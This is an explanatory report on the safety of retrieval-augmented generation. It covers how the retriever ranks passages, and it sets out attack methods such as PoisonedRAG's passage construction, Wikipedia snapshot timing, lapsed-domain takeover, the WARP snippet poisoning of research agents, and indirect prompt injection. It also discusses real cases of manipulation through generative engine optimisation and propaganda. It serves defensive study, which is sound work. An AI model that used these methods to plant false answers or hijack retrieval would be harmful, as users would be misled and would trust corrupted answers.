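# The safety of retrieval-augmented generation: how retrieved documents change what AI systems say, and what can be done

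## How retrieved documents reach an AI system's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question and places them in a language model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Without RAG, the model answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge ends at a cutoff date, leaves out private material such as a company's contracts, and includes no record of where a given statement came from. Search engines that write an answer above the links use RAG, as do many customer support chatbots and legal research assistants.

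*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name and described a system that answered questions using a copy of Wikipedia. Later systems are more elaborate, but a question still passes through roughly the same steps.

### From question to answer

Take the question "When did we go to the moon?", an example from OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers.

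Before anyone asks a question, software splits the system's collection of documents, called its corpus, into passages short enough to search. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each passage repeats 400 tokens of the one before it so that a sentence near a cut still appears whole in one of them. Splitting can still separate a passage from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a passage from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter, while the company's name and the date are in another passage. Anthropic's remedy is to have a model write a short note on where the passage comes from and attach it before indexing. Splitting can also separate a passage from a warning, or from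 the line that shows a forum post is a joke.

An embedding model then converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. A database stores these lists. When the question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too, and compares it with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison like this:

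S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the models that turn them into embeddings (often one model does both). Sim measures how close two embeddings are. One common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Another is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. The score of a passage is how close its meaning is to that of the question.

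OpenAI's example compares three passages with a question by cosine similarity. "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 65%, a sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a delicious moon cake scores 28%. Counting shared words would reverse the order, with the moon cake sentence first at 40% and the lunar landing sentence last at zero, because it shares no words with the question.

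The component that does this ranking, called the retriever, passes on only the k highest-scoring passages, known as the top-k. If k is 2, it leaves out the moon cake passage. Real systems use larger values; OpenAI's service returns up to ten results unless the developer asks for more. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the embeddings, because embeddings can miss exact strings. For example, a search for one error code may return text about error codes in general. Anthropic describes a further step called reranking, in which another model scores a longer list of candidates against the question and keeps the best ones. Anthropic's setup narrows 150 candidates to 20. Some systems also rewrite the question before searching, so the retriever may search for different words from the ones the user typed.

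All of these scores measure relevance, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A passage that dated the first landing to July 1972 would very likely score about as well as the correct one, because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

The system now joins its instructions, the chosen passages and the question into a single text. This is the context, everything that the model reads before it answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the step as:

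r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

The response r is what the model G produces from the instruction i, the top-k documents D_k and the question q. The sign ⊕ stands for a template that puts these pieces one after another. Without retrieval, the model receives only the instruction and the question. For the moon question, the context would hold an instruction to answer from the documents, the passages about the landing and about Armstrong, and the question. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each token depending on all the text before it, and the user reads that the landing took place in July 1969.

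The instruction commonly either tells the model to use only the retrieved documents or lets it add its built-in knowledge. Both versions are sentences in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

The 2020 system paired each passage with the question separately, calculated how likely each possible answer was given that passage, and then combined the results, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Systems today usually put all the passages into one context instead, where each can affect how the model reads the others.

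### Company collections, live search and research agents

Products use much the same formula for the answer, but they differ in where the documents come from and how many times the system searches for them.

The simplest case is a closed corpus, such as a company's manuals, contracts or support tickets in an index that the company runs. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the owner knows the sources in advance, few people can write to them, and one question usually triggers one retrieval. "Closed" refers to the index, which can still contain text written by outsiders, such as customers' support tickets. If the collection is small, the retriever may be unnecessary. Anthropic suggests that a developer with less than 200,000 tokens of material, about 500 pages, can put all of it into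 the prompt. Every document then reaches the model with every question.

With live web search, the corpus is in effect the whole indexed web, and a search engine does the ranking. In the simplest version, according to OpenAI, the model sends the user's query to a search tool and answers from the top results, with no planning in between. Some systems fetch the full page behind each result, while others read only the snippet that a search engine shows under a link, which is about 25 words long. A dozen words added to a page make up about a third of what the model reads from that page if they appear in the snippet, but only a tiny fraction if the model reads the full page and they are at the bottom of a long discussion thread.

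A deep-research agent breaks a question into parts, searches for each, reads the results and searches again, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Web search* recommends a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, because such a model can refine its searches as it reads. The agent may issue dozens of queries, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the queries' wording in advance, since it changes from run to run. Because the agent reads between searches, a document that enters the context early can influence later searches.

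Some agents also mix public and private sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which several Claude agents search the web, Google Workspace and any other services the user has connected. The agents can then use a stranger's web page and the user's own files in the same task.

### Why researchers expected retrieval to add safety

Lewis and colleagues identified three problems with models that rely on built-in knowledge alone. That knowledge is hard to correct or extend, the model cannot show where a statement came from, and it sometimes produces plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Retrieval was meant to help with all three. The system's owner can update it by replacing the index, without retraining the model. The team demonstrated this by replacing a 2016 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 and asking who held various political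 offices. Readers can check an answer by opening the passage behind it. A model given the relevant facts should also be less likely to hallucinate.

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. This was harder because the system had to work out what to look up from a whole conversation. Chatbots needed retrieval because even capable models made factual errors without it. When someone asked GPT-3, then among the most capable models, about the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, it described him as a former Go champion.

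An and colleagues reconstruct roughly how this case for accuracy was extended to safety. Documents shape the answer, so if the owner keeps unsafe statements out of them, the answers ought to be safer than those of the bare model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, call this the conventional wisdom, with deliberate poisoning of the corpus as the main recognised danger, and add that recent work has upended it. Even without that work, the argument has a gap, because a model that follows its sources more closely will also follow bad ones more closely, and an accurate source can still contain something that a particular user should not get.

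Lewis and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias". They also listed it as an advantage that the system's memory was "human-writable", meaning that a person could change the information the system used by editing text. This helps the system's owner, but it also lets anyone else who can edit the text change that information.

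### Four ways for a document to cause harm

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to answer into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation and the final response. Its main point is that an attacker can change the answer by changing only the outside sources, without touching the model or the user's prompt. Some of the failures described below involve no attacker.

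| Failure | Who causes it | What the document contains | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | Someone who wants the system to give a particular wrong answer | A false statement, worded to match the target question | A wrong answer, perhaps with a citation |
| Documents with instructions | Someone who wants to control the model | Text addressed to the model, sometimes invisible to human readers | A slanted summary, a bad link, or nothing unusual while the system does something else |
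| Documents that weaken refusals | Often nobody, apart from the user who makes a harmful request | Often accurate and harmless text on the topic | An answer that the model would have refused to give without documents |
| Dangerous or fraudulent material | Scammers, malware authors and careless or joking posters, who may never have thought about AI | A scam, a malicious download or bad advice | The same material, passed on as a recommendation |

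Planting false documents to get a chosen answer is usually called knowledge poisoning. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions in a document so that a model that reads it obeys them. This report uses "harmful context effect" to mean that a model refuses harmful requests less often because documents are in its context, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

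The case in the last row of the table looks like poisoning but has a different origin. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. According to Zhang and colleagues, the advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had planted it for a machine to find. Greshake and colleagues also mention early search chatbots that, without any attack, mixed up trusted and untrusted sources and even cited one another's misinformation. Similarly, a fraudulent shop is built to fool people, but an AI system can send users to it.

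(Xu and colleagues also cover the theft of private documents by users who ask probing questions. There the document is the thing stolen, and the answer need not be wrong or harmful to the person who reads it.)

All four failures involve the ⊕ in the formula. It puts the developer's instructions, which the system should trust, and the retrieved passages, which may come from anybody, into the same context as the same kind of input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem to SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the typed text as data that the database engine can never interpret as a command. Language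 models have no equivalent protection. They predict the next token from all the text so far, and they "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Developers can put labels around the retrieved passages, which can help, but the labels are also just text in the same context.

David C's argument concerns instructions, but it also applies, a little less directly, to the other failures. Suppose the false passage about July 1972 appears next to the true one about July 1969. Nothing in the context forces the model to give a space agency's archive more weight than an anonymous comment. The two sentences are similar, and the model's answer depends on their wording, how many passages agree, and what the model learned in training.

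Whether a model refuses a harmful question depends on the whole context, so adding five paragraphs from an encyclopedia before or after the question can change the response. An and colleagues suspect that an instruction to summarise sources does not resemble the situations in which developers trained the model to refuse, which would explain why even harmless text can have this effect.

Fraudulent material is harder to spot in an AI system's answer than in search results. Someone looking through search results can notice an odd web address, a shabby page or a post that is eleven years old. Many of these cues are lost when the system extracts the text, and its answer has the same confident tone whatever the source.

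Developers cannot solve this problem by training the model to ignore retrieved documents, because retrieval is meant to let documents change the answer. For example, a company that changes its refund policy in the morning wants its chatbot to give customers the new policy that afternoon.

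## Finding out who can change the documents a system relies on

Anyone who can write to a corpus can influence the answers, so a team building a RAG system should first list every source the system retrieves from. For each source, the team needs to know who can write to it, how quickly a bad edit is removed, and who would gain from making one. A typical inventory might look like this, though the private entries vary by company.

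| Source | Who can write to it | How long a bad edit lasts | Who might gain from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company drive | Staff, contractors, anyone with an editing link | Until someone happens to notice | A dishonest insider, or a supplier whose brochure is on the drive |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Until the recipient or a spam filter deletes it | Fraudsters, salespeople |
| Support tickets | Customers, and often anyone who fills in the form | Often for good, because companies keep tickets as records | A customer who wants a refund |
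| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Usually minutes or hours, sometimes years | Companies, governments, hoaxers |
| Forums | Anyone with an account | Until a moderator removes it, which may be never | Sellers of whatever the forum discusses |
| Ordinary websites | The owner, outside contributors, hackers | As long as the owner leaves it up | Usually the owner |
| Lapsed domains | Whoever buys the name | As long as the buyer keeps paying | Spammers who want the old site's reputation |

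Researchers who study poisoning of RAG systems usually assume that the attacker can write to the corpus. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is often unrealistic for a private or curated collection. A company can use the inventory to check whether it is realistic for its own collection.

On a shared drive, the permissions mostly show who can change a document. A folder that only the legal team can edit needs a separate line in the inventory from one that anyone with the link can edit. Permissions are less help with email and support tickets, which outsiders write. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that an agent promised a refund after 90 days, when the real limit is 30. The ticket is an accurate record of what the customer wrote, but if the retriever picks it for the question "How long do I have to return this?", the model reads a false statement of company policy.

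Deleting the ticket may not remove a bad edit immediately, because the index keeps its own copy until the software next updates it. Search engines have a similar lag, so they can go on supplying text from a web page after its owner has taken it down.

### Wikipedia, live and copied

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change, so it is possible to measure how long bad edits last. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined 18 months of edits to the English edition and measured how long reverted edits had stayed up. Half were reversed within about five minutes and 90% within a day. The average was higher, at 2.5 hours, because a minority of edits lasted much longer.

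These figures cover only the edits that somebody caught. Zhang and colleagues recount that a single editor on the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade.

A system that searches Wikipedia's live site is at risk from a bad edit only while the edit is on the page or in the search engine's copy. Many systems instead use a downloaded copy, as Lewis and colleagues did in 2020. Wikipedia publishes these copies, called snapshots, twice a month. If a false sentence is on the page when the copying software reaches it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. At the time of the study, the software copied the English articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace over nearly a day. An attacker could use the previous snapshot to predict when the software would reach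 a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

Carlini and colleagues estimated how many malicious edits could get into a snapshot this way. They imagined one edit to every article, timed for shortly before the copying. In simplified notation, their estimate is an average over all N articles:

share = (1/N) Σ (1 − r_i) × s_i

r_i is the probability that an editor reverts the change to article i before the software copies it, and s_i is 1 if the edit is made in time and 0 if it is too late. Making the edit earlier reduces the risk of missing the snapshot but gives editors more time to catch the change. With the timing that best balanced these risks, the share was 6.5%.

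People sometimes quote this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could edit, but almost anyone can edit nearly all of it. The 6.5% is the share of articles whose malicious edit would end up in the snapshot, and it depends on several assumptions. Wikipedia would have to let the attacker make millions of edits without limiting or banning the accounts, which the researchers themselves consider unlikely. They also assumed that editors would take as long to revert these edits as they take with ordinary ones, although a plausible wrong date might well last longer than an obvious insult. And they allowed only one attempt per article. Someone who cares about a single article can try again at every snapshot, so for that person the average means little. (The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons.)

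Smaller editions were often more exposed, mainly because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%.

The study was about training data, but a RAG system built on the same snapshot gets the same bad edits. The researchers suggested, as one remedy, holding a snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, waiting a day would let editors catch 90% of the bad edits they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. A company that indexes Wikipedia can do much the same by comparing its copy with the live pages a day later.

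### Websites and lapsed domains

The name of an ordinary website is an imperfect guide to who wrote its pages, even though the owner decides what appears there. Google's spam policies, which explain what can get a site demoted or removed from its search results, give the example of an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans written by another company. They also cover hackers who add text to a page that search engines can read but the owner may not see. An inventory that lists "university websites" as a trusted source would include both kinds of page.

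Trusted sites can also change owners. A domain name is in effect leased, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can take it over. The new owner then controls every page at that address, including pages that other sites still link to and that a RAG system may still list as approved sources. Google's examples of such takeovers include casino content on what was once an elementary school's site and medical products sold on what was once a medical charity's site.

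Carlini and colleagues measured this risk for image datasets, which are published as lists of web addresses. Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains, from about 0.1% in one list from 2023 to 6.5% in one from 2010. Controlling at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset cost no more than $60 a year, and that share is enough for some poisoning attacks on training data. In RAG, a single page can be enough if the retriever picks it.

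To see whether anyone had already done this, the team looked in two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found nothing malicious, only one domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. The same check works for a list of approved websites. Whoever maintains the list can record each domain's registration details when adding the site, look them up again from time to time, and reread the pages if the owner has changed.

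### Which pages keep coming back

For a system that searches the web, a full inventory is impossible. But an attacker does not need the whole web either, only a page that the system is likely to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often the same pages come back when people ask related questions. Their recurrence score for a page u is

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)], summed over the questions q in Q

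Q is a set of questions on one topic, |Q| is the number of questions in it, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that system A retrieves for question q. The bracketed term is 1 if u is among those pages and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of questions for which the system retrieves u. For example, a research agent called OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 phrasings of a question about two vacuum cleaners, which gives the video a score of 1.

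The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and logged every web address the agents retrieved. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. Each topic had one to three basic questions and ten rephrasings of each. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the addresses for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. For each agent, more than half of this content came from Reddit.

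These shares probably understate how much outsiders can write to. The count included eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, but left out sites such as Yelp and Xfinity's customer forum, which also appear as sources in the agents' reports.

In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some user-generated page for two or more questions. The number of these pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 for the questions about leaving Comcast, a US internet provider, but only one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect official health sites dominate the results. Some pages also recurred across agents. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 in common, so an edit to one of those pages could affect users of both.

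For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the sources that a report cited. User-generated pages made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). These rates don't measure how much safer OpenAI's agent is, because it cited only about four sources per report to Gemini's 29 and may have read forum threads without citing them. The gap could come from differences in what the agents retrieve, use, or cite.

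A team with access to its own system's logs can take the questions that matter most, write about ten phrasings of each, and record every page retrieved, including those that the answer does not cite. It then calculates the score for each page and checks the highest-scoring pages against the inventory. A score of 0.8 is little cause for concern if only a government agency can edit the page, but if the page is a forum thread, one new comment could reach the model in four out of five questions on the topic. The same method works for passages in a company index. Search results and agents' queries change, so the team needs to repeat the measurement.

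A high score does not guarantee that an attack would work, because the system may cut off the page before the relevant passage or process the passage without using it. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack to find out how often that happens.

### What thirteen added words did

The researchers called the attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. For each topic they invented something to promote, such as a restaurant, a dating app or a cryptocurrency, and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words. They targeted the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often for that topic. Their software sat between the agent and the search service and added the recommendation to the page's search snippet whenever the page came up, so nothing was posted to the real web. If the search did not return the page, the agent saw ordinary results.

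One recommendation, in the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, was for an invented Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report listed the restaurant among real ones, called it highly recommended, and cited the thread.

For the attack to succeed, the page has to come up, and the agent then has to name the invented product in its report. The first of these is the exposure rate, the share of runs in which the planted text reaches the model. As no report named a product without exposure, the overall rate is a simple product:

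P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named | exposed)

For Co-STORM, the text reached the model in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the product in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cites the altered page, if exposed | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Report names the product, if exposed | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
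| Report names the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, with three altered pages | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. According to the results, this range is the share of reports that named the product in runs where the planted text reached the model. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product.

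The agents differ largely because they handle search results differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes without filtering, which explains the 100%. STORM has several simulated experts research the topic from different angles, and some of them skip the planted text. OmniThink compares embeddings and gives the writing model only the three most similar pieces of text for each section of the report, so the recommendation is often left out.

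Zhang and colleagues call Co-STORM the most susceptible of the three systems, which is true once the altered text has reached the model. But STORM named the invented product more often overall. It retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with Co-STORM's 12 or 13, which made it more likely to come across the altered page.

A shorter text worked less well. In a separate test on the Comcast questions, about eight words got the agents to cite the page in most exposed runs, but they named the product in only 15–43% of them. With 13 words, they named it in 50–72%.

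The researchers also tested agents that read whole pages instead of snippets, by adding about 130 words to the end of each of three Reddit threads. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of what the agents read. Co-STORM still named the product in 52.5% of exposed runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. The end of a thread is the worst place for an attacker to add text, because systems that shorten long pages usually cut from the end.

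After moderators reported real attempts to manipulate discussions of supplements, the team ran a larger test on that subject. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a compound, usually one with little evidence behind it, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that does not exist. The planted text reached the model for 99 questions (21.5%), and the fake compound appeared in 46 reports (10%). When the agent saw the planted text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and the target page came up less often.

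These results all come from agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to write their reports. A stronger model might be more likely to discount claims about an unknown brand, or it might follow its sources more closely. The researchers also chose topics where they expected forum posts to matter and manipulators to have something to gain, so the percentages do not apply to questions in general. They picked their targets by watching the agents' searches, while a real attacker would usually have to guess from ordinary search results. They did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. They also did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have meant publishing false material on the live web.

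### Attempts on the live web

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a false but harmless article on his personal website. It ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put him first. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that he credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

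This was an easy test for an attacker because nobody else had written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. If only one page on the web answers a question, the retriever will find it, and the model has nothing to compare it with. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own article and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his claim had the advantage by then because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

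Businesses do the same thing for money. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), sometimes called answer engine optimisation, means shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as clearer product pages, but some is not. In examples Gizmodo lists from Germain's reporting, a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI system to call its products free from side effects, and questions about hair transplant clinics and gold investments produced answers taken from the companies' press releases. Scammers have planted fake customer support numbers in a similar way.

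Many of these companies need only their own blog. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations in late 2025 and found that about two-thirds of its sources were blogs and online lists. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts it cited were dated that year. BGR infers that recency counts for more than accuracy, but companies also update such lists constantly, so the figure alone doesn't establish that. Companies that publish "ten best" lists often include themselves, which is worth noting in the inventory's last column.

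Other sellers post on forums to influence AI answers. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They wrote in their announcement that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation), according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) adds that users can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

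A moderator described a suspected case in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After others had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind it and used bots for some of the comments. Anyone who checked the thread on its first day would have found no link.

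### Propaganda sites and missing information

Governments also have reasons to influence AI answers. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources (Meduza, 2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In a study published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims more than 33% of the time, according to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*. NewsGuard believes the network is aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic some researchers call "LLM grooming".

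The test shows that chatbots repeated the claims, but it doesn't always show where they got them. According to Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. A link is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page. Without one, the claim may have come from training data or from another website. The network's material also spreads through more reputable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's pages.

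Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree with NewsGuard about the cause. They tested chatbots under controlled conditions and concluded that the chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information, not because of successful manipulation. In their view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because few reliable outlets have covered the claim, much as the chatbots cited Germain because nobody else had written about hot dogs and journalists.

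The two explanations are compatible, since flooding the web works best where there is little else to find. But they suggest different precautions. A list of known propaganda sites should help a good deal if grooming is the main problem. If the problem is missing information, another site will replace the first when it is blocked, so a team also needs to know which of its users' questions have few reliable sources. The team can find these questions in the logs from the recurrence measurement, which record how many independent pages the system found for each question.

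Chatbots still cite propaganda sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. According to The Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*, about 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Some of the questions were deliberately slanted, and an answer can cite state media to report what Russia claims, so this figure is not a rate of false answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including its claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

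### What Google, OpenAI and Reddit have done

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Their systems soon gave different answers about hot dogs. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google replied that no technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT, after some prodding, described Germain's ranking as misleading or humorous. However, correcting one well-known answer is easier than fixing the underlying weakness. Germain had also written about invented traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and when Scientific American's interviewer searched for them, the AI Overview described two of them as real.

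On May 15, 2026, Google changed its spam policies to state that they cover AI-generated answers in Search and that attempts to manipulate those answers are spam. According to PPC Land (2026), the change applied existing rules and added no new ones. On the same day, Google (2026) published advice for website owners that includes a section on common misconceptions about GEO. Google has also updated its spam filters unusually often this year. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, reports that Google explained this by saying there is far more new content than before and that it now uses AI to catch more of the spam.

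A Google spokesperson told the BBC that AI Overviews were 99% spam-free, according to BGR. Even if that is right on average, the share could be lower for rarely asked questions, where data voids are most common. BGR also reports Google saying that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new to it.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human is behind them. Volunteers still do much of the work. Hal Triedman, who co-wrote the WARP study, argues that AI companies are relying on the judgment of forum moderators and Wikipedia editors just as manipulation is putting both groups under strain.

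Dropping user-generated sites from the search results would close this route, but it would also remove the genuine advice that people post there. If those sites remain, a single sentence in a real discussion is hard for anyone to police. Google can demote a spam site, but it has little reason to demote a popular Reddit thread because of one comment. Tingwei Zhang, the study's lead author, told 404 Media that a moderator cannot reasonably forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because an AI system might rely on what they say.

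## Testing whether false documents change the answer

No other page mentioned the invented restaurant in Austin, so nothing contradicted it. When the corpus already answers a question correctly, a false answer has to outweigh the true documents and often the model's built-in knowledge. Zou and colleagues measured how often false answers succeed in this case, using their PoisonedRAG attack. The paper appeared online in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and many later studies of knowledge poisoning reuse the paper's definitions and test questions.

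The attacker picks M questions and a false answer for each. For "When did we go to the moon?", the false answer might be July 1972. The attacker then writes N texts for each question and gets them into the corpus. The aim is to find the set of planted texts Γ that makes this expression as large as possible:

(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Q_i; E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i], summed over the M questions

D is the corpus before the attack, and D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted texts added. E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages the retriever returns for question Q_i, and R_i is the false answer chosen for that question. The bracketed term is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

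Solving this exactly would take full knowledge of the corpus, the retriever and the model. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can't read the corpus or query the model, so they replace the exact problem with two conditions that each planted text should meet.

### Being retrieved and being believed

The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the top-k passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition requires a model to give the attacker's chosen answer when the planted text is the only passage it reads. The attacker can't predict which other passages will be retrieved, but can easily test the text alone on another model. A text that fails alone is unlikely to succeed alongside other passages.

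The two conditions can conflict. Nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself, but a document that only repeats the question contains no answer. A paragraph that asserts the false answer may not be similar enough to the question to reach the top-k. PoisonedRAG gets around this by joining two pieces of text:

P = S ⊕ I

The passage I is about 30 words long and presents the false answer as fact. The attacker has a language model write it, then has it rewritten until a model that reads only I gives the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. S comes before I and only has to get the text retrieved. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever the system uses can use the exact target question as S, which raises the similarity score under almost any embedding model without weakening the claim in I.

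The researchers also tested each piece separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. With S alone, planted texts filled all five places in the context, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. With I alone, planted texts filled 48% of the places, and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time. With both pieces, it gave the false answer 97% of the time.

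An attacker who knows the retriever, which is realistic because many embedding models are free to download, can use software to swap words in S and raise its score. The swaps got more planted texts retrieved but did not raise the success rate. On Natural Questions, planted texts rose from 96% to 100% of the texts retrieved, while the success rate stayed at 97%. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the success rate fell from 91% to 90%. The researchers suspect that the swaps slightly garble the text's meaning. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore offers little protection, and a team testing its own system can start with the version without word swaps.

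### A worked case with five places

Suppose the system passes five passages to the model. The scores below are invented.

| Place | No attack | One planted text | Five planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True, 0.82 | **Planted, 0.91** | **Planted, 0.91** |
| 2 | True, 0.80 | True, 0.82 | **Planted, 0.90** |
| 3 | True, 0.77 | True, 0.80 | **Planted, 0.89** |
| 4 | True, 0.75 | True, 0.77 | **Planted, 0.88** |
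| 5 | True, 0.72 | True, 0.75 | **Planted, 0.86** |

A single planted text pushes out only the lowest-ranked true passage, so the model receives one passage that dates the landing to 1972 and four that date it to 1969. Five planted texts push out all five true passages. The true passages are still in the corpus, but the model doesn't receive them, so the false date can conflict only with what the model learned in training.

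In an appendix, Zou and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded depending on how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

One false text retrieved with four others changes the answer almost half the time, partly because the other four often don't contain the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested the Reddit threads, checked the top five passages for 50 of these questions in a clean corpus in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A planted text in a real system may therefore be retrieved alongside only one or two passages that contradict it.

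Even when all five planted texts reach the model, the attack rarely depends on more than one of them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 successful attacks on Natural Questions and found that in 91 of them, at least one planted text was enough to produce the false answer by itself.

### What PoisonedRAG achieved

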